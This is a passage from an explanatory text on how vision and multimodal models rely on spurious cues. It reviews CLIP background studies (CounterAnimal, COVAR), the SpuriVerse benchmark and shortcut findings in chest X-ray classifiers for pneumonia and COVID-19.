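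Agreement between networks helps only if they use different cues. Two networks that both follow colour agree on every image in both environments. A network that follows colour and one that follows shape disagree more than twice as often in the test environment as in training. That would warn the developer that something has changed, but it would not show which network to trust. ERM on the training data produces mostly networks that follow colour, so a developer would have to train one that follows shape on purpose.

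A small labelled sample is much more dependable. With 200 labelled images from the new environment, the standard error of a measured accuracy is at most 3.5 points. That is too imprecise to rank two similar networks but easily precise enough to distinguish 85% accuracy from 10%. If the shortcut fails only on a subset of the images, a random sample of 200 may not include enough of them to show the failure.

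## Auditing models trained on web-scale data

A developer with the 1,000 photographs of cows and camels can count how many cows stand on grass, but nobody can do the same for a CLIP model's training images. LAION-2B, a public collection used to train some CLIP models, holds about two billion captioned images, and OpenAI has kept the training images for its own CLIP models private. Even with access to the images, a tester would have to choose which of many possible cues to count, as did the researchers who linked camera settings to captions.

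Existing test sets are a poor guide to whether these models rely on shortcuts. CLIP models do much better than ImageNet-trained networks on many variants of ImageNet, but researchers designed most of those variants to expose those networks' weaknesses. CLIP's training data also contain some of the standard out-of-distribution test images. Testers therefore look for images that a model gets wrong and try to work out which cue caused the errors.

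### How a background affects a caption match

CLIP converts an image and a caption into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and measures how closely the embeddings point in the same direction. Training raises this similarity for images and captions that belong together. If most pictures with "polar bear" in the caption show snow, a model can match these pictures to their captions better by treating snow as evidence for those words.

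Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, measured how separately a model represents an object and its background. They pasted random objects onto random scenes to make 300,000 composite images and calculated

S = v_ab · (v_a + v_b) / (‖v_ab‖ × ‖v_a + v_b‖)

where v_a is the embedding of the object, v_b that of the background and v_ab that of the composite. If S is 1, the composite's embedding points in exactly the same direction as the sum of its parts. For vision transformers of one size, S was 0.82 for CLIP and 0.91 for SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same kind. It was between 0.66 and 0.75 for networks trained on class labels or on images alone.

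These scores need a baseline, because S is also high when all of a model's embeddings point in similar directions. If any two pictures had a similarity of 0.7, even a photograph unrelated to either part would score 0.76. Still, a roughly additive embedding would explain how a background can affect the answer, since the background's similarity to each caption would add to that caption's score. The CLIP model that Zaazou and Thomas tested scored 74.5% on average on Waterbirds and 51.3% on its worst group, without any training on that dataset.

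### CounterAnimal

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built a test from CLIP's own failures. They called it CounterAnimal and made it in four steps:

1. They took animal names from ImageNet and downloaded the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each from iNaturalist, a site where people share sightings of wildlife.
2. They removed photographs with a wrong label, damaged pixels, several kinds of animal or an animal that was hard to see.
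3. They labelled the background of each remaining photograph by hand, using 14 categories such as snow, grass, sky and human.
4. They ran one CLIP model on the photographs and kept the animals for which its accuracy differed by more than 5% between backgrounds. The background with the highest accuracy became the "easy" group and the one with the lowest became the "hard" group.

The result covers 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones. The model chooses among all 1,000 ImageNet class names. These are some of the results for the model that Wang and colleagues used to select the groups:

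| Animal | Easy background | Accuracy | Hard background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice bear (polar bear) | snow | 97.62% | grass | 70.91% |
| Flamingo | water | 79.70% | sky | 55.45% |
| Vulture | sky | 87.76% | tree | 41.84% |
| Dung beetle | earth | 56.92% | hand | 17.02% |

Because the selection used one model's accuracy, that model's gap is probably too large, since some backgrounds will have looked hard for it by chance. Its overall drop was 30.18 points, the largest among 21 CLIP models, and the next largest was 24.20. But every other model also lost at least 9.39 points on the hard group, so the split is not specific to that model.

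The next table compares six of the models. In names such as ViT-B/32, ViT stands for vision transformer, the letters after the hyphen give its size (from B for base up to bigG), and the number is the width in pixels of the tiles it divides an image into. DataComp and DFN are collections of captioned images from which researchers removed poorly matched pairs. The last column, calculated from the accuracies, is the error rate on the hard group divided by that on the easy group.

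| Model | Training images | Easy | Hard | Drop | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (used for selection) | LAION-400M | 67.13% | 36.95% | 30.18 | 1.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.18% | 53.18% | 20.00 | 1.7 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.23% | 66.27% | 15.96 | 1.9 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.57% | 76.96% | 10.61 | 1.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.29% | 79.90% | 9.39 | 1.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | DFN-2B | 90.77% | 80.55% | 10.22 | 2.1 |

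Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models and better-filtered data reduce reliance on spurious features, but more data alone does not. For a ViT-B/16, replacing LAION-400M with LAION-2B, which is five times larger, reduced the accuracy drop only from 20.94 to 20.00 points.

Size and filtering look less helpful when judged by the error ratio. Across all 21 models, the hard group had between 1.5 and 2.1 times as many errors per photograph as the easy group, and the ratio did not fall as models improved. Larger models make fewer mistakes in both groups, which shrinks the gap in points, but they don't clearly depend less on whatever separates the two groups.

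ImageNet-trained networks were more robust than CLIP models on CounterAnimal, the reverse of the usual result on ImageNet variants. Wang and colleagues also argue theoretically that CLIP's training objective offers no additional robustness. However, the comparison favours ImageNet networks because a CLIP model's failures determined the groups in CounterAnimal, just as the failures of ImageNet networks shaped many earlier tests. Together, the results show that each kind of model has weaknesses missed by tests built around the other kind's failures, but not that either kind is more robust in general.

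### How much of the gap comes from the background

A vulture photographed against the sky is usually flying with its wings spread, while one photographed in a tree is perched and may be partly hidden. The photographs differ in more than their background, so a lower score on vultures in trees does not prove that the model uses the sky as a cue.

In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP on images with the backgrounds removed. They used a segmentation model to produce a mask outlining each object, painted everything outside the mask grey, and cropped the image to the object before giving it to CLIP. They also tried AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that takes the mask as an extra input but still receives the background.

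| Model | Input | Gap between easy and hard |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | whole photograph | 15.0 points |
| CLIP | object on grey, cropped | 8.5 points |
| AlphaCLIP | whole photograph | 17.0 points |
| AlphaCLIP | photograph with object mask | 15.2 points |

If the backgrounds had caused the whole gap, removing them should have closed it, but in the CLIP result this closed 6.5 of the 15 points (43%). Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that the hard photographs may be 8 to 10 points harder for other reasons, and that background may not be the main cause of the gap. The AlphaCLIP result is weak evidence for this because that model still saw the background.

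That share is also uncertain, because cropping also enlarges the animal, which might help more with the hard photographs, and grey surroundings may themselves cause errors. The 8.5-point figure comes from a best case in which the researchers chose the mask that gave the correct label the highest probability. Choosing the mask without knowing the label gave a similar gap of 8.8 points.

*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) reached a stronger conclusion with a different method, Cluster-based Concept Importance. The method groups an image's tiles into clusters with similar embeddings, then blocks the model's attention to one cluster at a time. A cluster's importance is how much the similarity between image and caption falls when that cluster is blocked. Like removing tokens, this avoids missingness bias.

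For each error, they mapped the parts of the image that supported the model's wrong answer and compared the map with outlines of the object and the background. If the map mostly covered the background, they counted the error as background-driven. For the rest, they asked GPT-4o, a multimodal chat model from OpenAI, whether the wrong class looked similar to the right one.

On CounterAnimal, a CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Confusions between similar classes, such as jaguar and cheetah, made up 60.4% of all errors. Background-driven errors made up 6.23% of the errors in the easy group and 7.26% in the hard group. They therefore affected about 2.0% of the easy photographs and 3.4% of the hard ones, which explains only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rates.

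This method probably undercounts the effect of background, because a map of the evidence for a wrong answer cannot show a helpful cue that is missing. Suppose an ice bear alone gives a model evidence of 3.0 for "ice bear" and 3.2 for a white dog, and snow adds 0.5 to "ice bear". On snow, the model correctly predicts "ice bear", 3.5 to 3.2. On grass, it predicts "dog", and the map for "dog" covers only the animal because the grass contributed nothing. The method would count this as a confusion between similar animals, although the model would have classified the same bear correctly on snow.

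The 6.5-point and 1.4-point figures therefore measure different things, on CLIP models of different sizes. Both imply that reliance on background doesn't explain the whole CounterAnimal gap. Agarwal and colleagues also point out that high accuracy on the easy group doesn't show that a model relies on the animal. In one of their examples, CLIP correctly identifies a water ouzel from the water around it.

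### COVAR: changing one factor at a time

To separate these causes, Agarwal and colleagues built COVAR ("controlled variants"). They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes, including animals and vehicles. An image-editing model placed each object on 20 kinds of background, such as a beach, a kitchen or a railway track, for a total of 33,000 images. They then made 11 altered copies of each image: four with the object at different sizes, two from different viewpoints, and one each with a horizontal flip, vertical flip, shift in position, crop and rotation. The full set has 396,000 images.

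A CLIP ViT-B/16 was on average 23.78 points less accurate on the new backgrounds than on the original photographs. Accuracy hardly changed for some classes and fell by more than 50 points for others. The maps traced 15.6% of errors to the background, compared with 6.7% on CounterAnimal.

Agarwal and colleagues then tested 18 models, including several versions of SigLIP. The table shows six of them.

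| Model and training images | Accuracy, new backgrounds | Accuracy, object size also changed | Share of errors from background, new backgrounds | Share of errors from background, object size also changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 47.9% | 22.1% | 14.0% | 38.2% |
| ViT-B/32, DataComp-1B | 55.8% | 24.2% | 23.6% | 50.7% |
| ViT-B/16, DataComp-1B | 55.7% | 27.2% | 14.2% | 30.5% |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 59.7% | 30.1% | 16.9% | 35.5% |
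| ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | 62.2% | 32.6% | 15.7% | 30.2% |
| ViT-H/14, DFN-5B | 65.2% | 39.3% | 15.9% | 30.4% |

Changing the object's size raised the share of errors driven by the background more than any other change did. For the ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp-1B, these errors rose from about 6% of all images to about 20%. This is plausible because a smaller animal gives the model less evidence, so the surroundings have more influence on its prediction. A new viewpoint lowered the same model's accuracy slightly more than a new size did, to 30.3%, but raised the share of errors driven by the background only from 15.7% to 17.1%, so most of that loss seems to have other causes.

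Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a larger model alone does not remove the problem, but that smaller tiles and curated training data help. The evidence is fairly consistent for tiles but mixed for curated data. Among the ViT-L/14 models, the one trained on DataComp-1B had a lower share of background-driven errors than the one trained on LAION-2B, but nearly the same share as OpenAI's when object size changed. Among the ViT-B/32 models, the one trained on DataComp-1B had a share of 50.7%, much higher than OpenAI's and the highest in the comparison.

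COVAR improves on CounterAnimal by placing the same object on every background, but it does not fully solve the problem of strange-looking edits. Agarwal and colleagues measured the 23.78-point drop against the original photographs rather than against edited ones with a typical background, so some of the drop may come from the editing. Their estimates of background-driven errors also have the weakness illustrated by the bear-on-grass example.

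### Searching CLIP's internal components

CounterAnimal and COVAR test for one kind of cue that the researchers chose in advance. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) instead searched CLIP's internal features in *From What to How*. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an embedding as a sum of a few patterns, called components, from a large dictionary. Theirs had 30,000 components and used at most 64 for each image. A component often responds to something recognizable, such as text in the picture or a kind of object.

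The researchers estimated how much component j contributes to the match between an image and a caption as

R_j ≈ a_j × ∂y/∂a_j

where a_j is how strongly the component responds and y is the similarity between image and caption. This approximates how far the similarity would fall if the component were switched off. For each ImageNet class, they calculated the mean and standard deviation of R_j over the training images. They then looked at images of other things that the model confidently matched to that class, and flagged any component whose contribution was more than three standard deviations above its mean.

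After inspecting the flagged components, Dreyer and colleagues listed more than 220 failures of four kinds:

- words with several meanings, such as "crane" for a bird and a machine
- compound names, such as "Egyptian cat"
- writing that appears in the image
- spurious visual correlations

Only the last kind is clearly a shortcut. The first two come from matching images to ambiguous words, a problem that a classifier with fixed class labels doesn't have.

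They then compared matching images to captions with training a linear classifier on image embeddings, using the same CLIP model for both. They measured how well each method ranked real images of a class above the misleading ones. Caption matching was more robust to spurious correlations but much worse with ambiguous names and writing in the image. Larger CLIP models did better on all of these, and more detailed captions also helped, especially when images contained writing.

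*Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) supports the result on spurious correlations. It compared accuracy on images where a class's spurious features are strong with accuracy on images where they are weak. Adding a linear classifier trained on ImageNet to a fixed CLIP image encoder significantly lowered accuracy on the images with weak spurious features, relative to what accuracy on the other images would predict. This is probably because the classifier learns ImageNet's correlations.

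The comparison may still favour caption matching. The misleading images in Dreyer and colleagues' test included 50 artefacts that earlier researchers had found in ImageNet, and the linear classifiers were trained on ImageNet labels. A test made from correlations in LAION might give a different result.

Dreyer and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on a CLIP model for skin lesions and found that it associated a reddish tint with lesions other than melanoma. Adding red to the images lowered accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised it on other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%. They then retrained the classifier while randomly varying the embeddings along the direction that encodes the tint. After that, adding red lowered accuracy on melanomas by about 5 points.

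### SpuriVerse: questions for chat models

A multimodal chat model answers questions about pictures in words, so its possible errors are not limited to a list of classes. Testing one by asking which cues it uses is unreliable. MM-SpuBench, an earlier benchmark, asks a model to choose the feature that best identifies an object, but a model may choose badly and still recognize the object by its shape. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, started from the mistakes GPT-4o made on ordinary questions:

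1. They ran GPT-4o on 55,911 multiple-choice questions from four existing benchmarks and collected its 11,225 errors.
2. They asked GPT-4o whether a spurious correlation could explain each error and which feature was responsible. This left 1,717 errors, and human reviewers accepted 194 of them.
3. For each accepted error, they had an image generator make ten pictures with the suspected feature and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. For example, a question about the weather might have sunny scenes with and without a person holding an umbrella.
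4. They kept the question if GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max scored at least 30 percentage points lower on the pictures with the feature.

This left 124 kinds of correlation. Each has one original photograph and the ten generated pictures that include the misleading feature, for a total of 1,364 questions.

The 30-point rule is lenient because a difference of three pictures out of ten can be enough to pass. If a feature had no effect and a model had a 50% chance of answering each picture correctly, the model would still pass by luck 13% of the time, and at least one of three such models would pass about a third of the time. Of the 194 cases, 124 (64%) passed, so most of these probably reflect a real effect, but some may not.

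The categories are broader than shortcuts in the strict sense. About a third of the cases involve things that often appear together, such as ski poles and skiing. The largest category, at 37.1%, is "visual predominance", where a model answers about the most prominent object in the picture instead of the one in question. Another covers look-alikes, such as a mannequin mistaken for a person. Errors in these last two categories may come from poor attention or poor perception rather than from a learned correlation.

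Yang and colleagues tested 15 models. The table shows a selection, with 1,240 randomly chosen questions from the same benchmarks as a comparison.

| Model | 124 original photographs | 1,240 generated pictures | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 37.90% | 42.58% | 73.06% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 37.90% | 42.42% | 77.58% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 37.10% | 42.90% | 78.79% |
| o4-mini | 33.06% | 51.45% | 82.02% |
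| o3 | 29.03% | 50.00% | 85.48% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.42% | 37.42% | 78.79% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.16% | 34.60% | 80.56% |
| GPT-4o | 15.32% | 47.02% | 82.74% |
| Random guessing | 40.70% | 40.70% | 40.70% |

The paper's headline best score of 37.1% belongs to Qwen-VL-Max, the best closed model, but two open models reached 37.9%. Every model scored below chance on the original photographs, as we would expect if a misleading feature steers a model towards a particular wrong answer. But with only 124 questions, the standard error of a score near 38% is about 4 points, so the best models are not clearly below chance.

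These scores describe models available by mid-2025. They are no guide to how the multimodal models of 2026 would do on the same questions.

### What choosing GPT-4o's errors does to the scores

Yang and colleagues collected the 124 original questions from GPT-4o's errors, so its score of 15.32% on them mainly shows that it sometimes gives a different answer on a second attempt. Ranking it against the other models on the original photographs would therefore be unfair. On the generated pictures, which were not chosen from its errors, it had the third-best score of the 15 models.

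The selection affects the other models too. A question that a strong model gets wrong is more likely to be hard, ambiguous or wrongly marked, so other models would also do badly on it even without a shared shortcut. The reviewers probably removed many such questions, but the gap between these photographs and the ordinary questions still reflects both the misleading feature and the selection. It would be cleaner to compare each model's results on generated pictures with and without the feature, as Yang and colleagues did in step 4.

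The method also misses shortcuts that GPT-4o doesn't use, so a model from another developer could have a serious weakness that never appears in the test. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the first bias and warn against treating a good score as proof that a model has no spurious correlations. Two members of their team did all the human review, and they left out open-ended questions because those are harder to mark.

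### Fine-tuning and its cost

Simple instructions improved GPT-4o's score on the original photographs somewhat. Asking it to reason step by step raised the score from 16.13% to 25.00%. Telling it to describe possible spurious features and then answer without using them raised the score to 41.94%, while its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by only about 2 points.

Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned two open models on 70% of the correlations, used 10% for validation, and tested them on the remaining 20%. The table gives averages over five random splits for one of the models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

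| Fine-tuning data | Original photographs | Generated pictures | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.20% | 41.92% | 81.20% |
| Original photographs | 45.60% | 45.12% | 81.36% |
| Generated pictures | 78.40% | 75.60% | 67.20% |
| Ordinary questions | 34.40% | 38.24% | 79.84% |
| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 64.80% | 64.64% | 74.48% |

Training on the generated pictures more than doubled accuracy on original photographs with unfamiliar correlations, to 78.40%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 14 points. Llama-3.2-11B's accuracy likewise rose from 41.60% to 80.00% on the original photographs and fell from 73.44% to 56.80% on ordinary questions.

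Yang and colleagues interpret the gain as a general skill of looking at the whole scene, and the loss as a sign that the models had relied on shortcuts for part of their ordinary performance. But the models could instead have learned to reject the obvious answer without looking more carefully, because the answer that the prominent feature suggests is wrong in every generated picture. This rule would work on new misleading pictures and fail on ordinary ones, where the obvious answer is usually right. It would be especially effective here because the guessing rate of 40.7% implies that at least two in five questions have only two options.

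Testing the fine-tuned models on the generated pictures that lack the misleading feature would help distinguish these explanations. A model that had learned to use the whole scene should do well on them, while one that had learned to reject the obvious answer should do worse than it did before fine-tuning.

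## Reports from medical imaging and robotics

A wrong answer about an everyday photograph usually does little harm, but a doctor may treat a patient or send them home partly because of how a classifier labels an X-ray. X-rays also carry cues that no researcher planted, such as the metal letter marking the patient's left or right side, the make of the scanner and the patient's position. Researchers who audited X-ray classifiers had to find such cues before testing whether the classifiers used them.

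### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 112,120 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from Indiana University's network. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images were labeled as pneumonia, compared with only 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% at Indiana.

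They trained a convolutional network, DenseNet-121, on NIH's images, on Mount Sinai's, and on both. They held back 20% of the patients at each of these two hospitals for testing and kept all of Indiana's images as an external test. The table gives the AUC, which is the chance that a network scores a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it.

| Training images | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana test |
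|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each network trained at one hospital did worse at the other, by 0.055 and 0.085. The network trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled images and 0.815 in Indiana. The pooled score is suspicious because this network was about as good within each hospital as the network trained there alone, so its advantage on the pooled images came from comparing images from different hospitals.

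A model can do well on such comparisons just by identifying the hospital. Judging from the published results, about 92% of the pooled test images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from NIH. A rule that scores images only by hospital, with Mount Sinai above NIH, would correctly rank a random pair of images, one with pneumonia and one without, about 74% of the time and tie about 25% of the time. Counting ties as half gives an AUC of 0.86. Zech and colleagues tested this rule and measured 0.861.

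They also trained a network to identify the hospital from the image, and it was right on 99.95% of NIH's test images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai's and 95.6% of Indiana's. The metal markers were strong clues, but cropping them out would not have hidden the hospital, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

The same problem can arise within a single hospital. Another network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 test images from Mount Sinai came from the inpatient wards or the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% compared with 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency department's images with inverted colours. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they inspected the images by hand.

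Being able to recognize the hospital from an image shows that the images contain the cue, but not that a pneumonia network uses it. To test whether it does, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of patients, with 10,000 from each hospital in every set. The overall pneumonia rate was always 5%, and only the split of cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, both hospitals pooled | AUC, Indiana |
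|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did on pooled data from the two training hospitals. This is strong evidence that they used the hospital as a cue. In Indiana, all four networks trained on unequal pneumonia rates did worse than the balanced one. The evidence that this cue hurt them there is weaker, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases. The 95% intervals for the balanced network (0.645 to 0.819) and the worst one (0.552 to 0.730) overlap.

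The same two steps would apply to a pathology model trained on tissue slides from several hospitals. A developer could check whether the model encodes which hospital a slide came from, then vary how often each hospital's training slides contain a tumour to see whether the model's diagnoses depend on the hospital.

The effect of a lower AUC is easier to see in a screening programme. Zech and colleagues set the threshold for each test set so that the network caught 95% of pneumonia cases. On the pooled images, the network trained on both hospitals raised a false alarm for 29% of the X-rays without pneumonia. On the Indiana images it did so for 77%, or about 2,900 false alarms to find 38 of the 39 cases.

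A shortcut may not explain all of this loss. Most of Mount Sinai's images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's patients were outpatients. Mount Sinai's positive labels also included cases where a radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. Zech and colleagues lacked the patient details to separate these influences.

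### COVID-19 from two sources

In 2020, research groups reported very accurate networks for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee doubted these results because of how the groups had assembled their data (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, preprint 2020, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021). The images with COVID-19 came from one source and the images without it from another, so any systematic difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis.

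Methods that train a network to ignore the source also fail with this design. If every sick patient comes from source A and every healthy one from source B, a network that cannot distinguish the two sources also cannot identify which patients are sick.

DeGrave and colleagues built two datasets:

- *Dataset I* followed the common recipe. The COVID-19 images came from an online collection of 408 X-rays taken from scientific publications and websites, and the others were NIH's 112,120 X-rays.
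- *Dataset II* had more similar sources, both in the Valencia region of Spain. It combined 1,596 COVID-19 images from a regional hospital system with 96,270 images from a single hospital.

They trained DenseNet-121 networks on each dataset and tested them on both. DeGrave and colleagues give these AUCs:

| Training data | Held-out images, same dataset | Other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 0.992 | 0.76 |
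| Dataset II | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The networks trained on Dataset I lost about 47% of their advantage over chance, and those trained on Dataset II lost about 60%. Drawing both groups of patients from one region did not prevent the loss.

The researchers then tested other explanations. Two simpler models, an older convolutional network and a linear classifier on fixed ImageNet features, had the same gap. The task itself might also have differed, because images that doctors choose for publication probably show clear signs of the disease, while many Valencian patients had tested positive but may not have had visible signs. Counting as positive only the Valencian images in which a radiologist had noted evidence of COVID-19 did not close the gap.

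To find the cues, DeGrave and colleagues started with attribution maps, which sometimes highlighted the lungs but also highlighted side markers, printed arrows, image edges and the outline of the heart. They then trained a generative network to make X-rays of patients without COVID-19 resemble those of patients with it, and the reverse. The network changed the lungs in medically sensible ways, but it also added or removed markers and altered the image borders. The classifiers usually assigned the altered images to the opposite class. This means the classifiers relied on something the network had changed, but it doesn't show how much they relied on the lungs rather than the markers, because the network changed both.

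Editing the images by hand did separate them. In one pair of X-rays, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers of a patient with COVID-19 and a patient without it. In another image, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where shoulders tended to appear in the COVID-19 images. The network's output is in log odds, which the table converts to probabilities.

| Edit | Log odds before | Log odds after | Probability of COVID-19 before | Probability after |
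|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative image receives the positive image's marker | −13.86 | −0.01 | about 1 in a million | 50% |
| Positive image receives the negative image's marker | 10.00 | 4.37 | 99.995% | 98.8% |
| Shoulders moved up in a negative image | −11.24 | −4.77 | about 1 in 76,000 | 0.8% |

As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size as the markers. Their p-values imply that no random swap lowered the positive image's score as much as the marker swap did, and only four raised the negative image's score more. The markers therefore had a specific and large effect. But in the second and third rows, swapping the markers would not have changed the answer at a 50% threshold, which suggests that these networks combined several cues.

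DeGrave and colleagues ran their experiments on networks they had trained themselves. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave explained that researchers usually published instructions for building their models rather than the trained models, and that the same instructions can produce many different networks. The team therefore built and audited hundreds of variants. Their main practical advice was that every hospital in a study should contribute patients both with and without the disease.

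### Why one good external result is weak evidence

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of COVID-19 account for only a minority of their networks' performance. Half of that performance disappeared on an external dataset, but their conclusion also requires that some of the remaining half came from shortcuts present in both datasets. They found that networks could predict a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam with AUCs of at least 0.949 on both familiar and external data. A classifier could therefore use these cues at a new hospital, but they would raise its score there only if they were still linked to the disease. DeGrave and colleagues found similar differences in positioning between sick and healthy patients in both datasets, but they did not measure how much of the external AUC came from this, so "a minority" is an inference.

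A network can pass an external test by relying on a cue that the training and test data share. For example, it could flag every portable scan as pneumonia, whatever the lungs look like.

| Hospital | Portable scans among patients with pneumonia | Portable scans among other patients | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 80% | 20% | 0.80 |
| External hospital B | 75% | 25% | 0.75 |
| External hospital C | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |

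A developer who tested only at hospital B would see a small drop in performance and might conclude that the network recognizes pneumonia. But at both A and B, the network would miss every patient with pneumonia who was well enough to walk to the X-ray room. Hospitals tend to have similar practices for deciding which patients go to the X-ray room, so adding a second or third external site helps only if one of them does this differently.

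A more useful check is to score the network separately on portable and standard scans. Its AUC would be 0.5 on each kind at all three hospitals. In the pneumonia study, splitting the pooled test images by hospital exposed the problem in the same way. The check only works if the cue has been recorded, and nobody at Mount Sinai had flagged the inverted colours.

A classifier may rely on a cue that holds at nearly every hospital and still be useless. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest tube. A network that detects the tube instead of the collapsed lung could score well wherever doctors use this treatment, but in an emergency department it could miss the patients who have not yet received a tube and most need the diagnosis.

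Published external results are often ambiguous for these reasons. The classifier in *An automated COVID-19 triage pipeline using artificial intelligence based on chest radiographs* had an AUC of 0.925 on internal data and 0.839 and 0.798 on two external sets. The network could be recognizing the disease slightly less well elsewhere, or it could be relying partly on a cue shared across the datasets. On 38 X-rays from patients who had tested positive but whose original reports were normal, the classifier labelled 17 correctly, while none of seven radiologists labelled more than two correctly. It may have detected lung changes that people overlook or used something outside the lungs, although its attribution maps highlighted lung lesions.

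A poor result on new data is also hard to interpret, and performance can drop even within one hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, trained a COVID-19 classifier that had an AUC of 0.76 on one group of patients and 0.67 on another from the same institution. The second group extended almost a year further into the pandemic, so the patients, the disease and the hospital's practices could all have changed. A good overall result on external data may hide poor performance on a large group of images, as in the X-ray subset that OODSelect found.

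### Editing X-rays to look for other diseases as cues

One disease can also serve as a cue for another. Very sick patients often have several findings on one X-ray, so a network may learn to raise its scores for all findings when it detects any one of them. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) tested this with an image generator that adds a chosen finding to a real X-ray and is designed to leave the rest of the anatomy unchanged.

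Two radiology readers first assessed 800 edited images without knowing which finding the researchers had requested. They judged 93% realistic. Six of the eight findings, such as an enlarged heart or a lung mass, were present in 89% to 99% of the images meant to show them. Cooke and colleagues dropped the other two, emphysema and lung nodules, because the editor added them only 76% and 70% of the time.

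They then took X-rays whose reports noted no abnormality and made six copies of each, adding a different finding to each copy. They ran four existing models on all seven versions. If adding a lung mass raises a model's score for hernia, the model may be using the mass as a cue for hernia.

All four models changed their scores for findings the researchers had not requested. In ElixrB, a large model pretrained on chest X-rays, scores for pneumonia and fluid in the lungs rose by 58 to 75 percentiles. Scores changed least overall in Ark+, another such model, but a lung mass still raised its scores for all other findings by 20 to 58 percentiles.

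Some of these increases may be correct, because the editor often added more than Cooke and colleagues asked for. The readers saw an enlarged heart in 92% of the images that were supposed to show only fluid in the lungs, and in 35% to 50% of the images for each other finding. A higher score for an enlarged heart is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut. Hernia gives a cleaner test, since the editor mostly did not add medically unrelated findings.

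The editor might also leave traces that affect a classifier but are invisible to people, as Cooke and colleagues acknowledge. A control would be to run the X-rays through the editor with a request for a normal chest and see whether the scores still change. Their reader study included no unedited X-rays for comparison, so the 93% figure may be too favourable.

Cooke and colleagues next trained their own classifier on NIH X-rays together with edited copies. Its AUC was 3% to 19% higher than that of a model trained only on real NIH images, both on NIH's test images and on those from MIMIC-CXR, the collection used to build the image generator. On external data it improved for five of the six findings, by 1% to 11%, though models trained on much larger collections still did better there. The new classifier mostly stopped raising its scores for findings that were absent. But because each edited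 image was meant to add only one finding, the classifier tended to underestimate a second finding when one was already present. This new link between diseases was also unreliable, though it was weaker than the original and in the opposite direction.

Medical vision language models can answer questions without using the image. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) argues that accuracy on the usual medical question sets overstates visual reasoning, because models can exploit patterns in the text. Its training method, CORAL, contrasts each image with a similar-looking real image that has a different label, to discourage models from giving the same answer whatever the image shows. Real images avoid the traces that editing might leave, but two patients' X-rays usually differ in more than the finding in question.

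### A robot arm among unfamiliar objects

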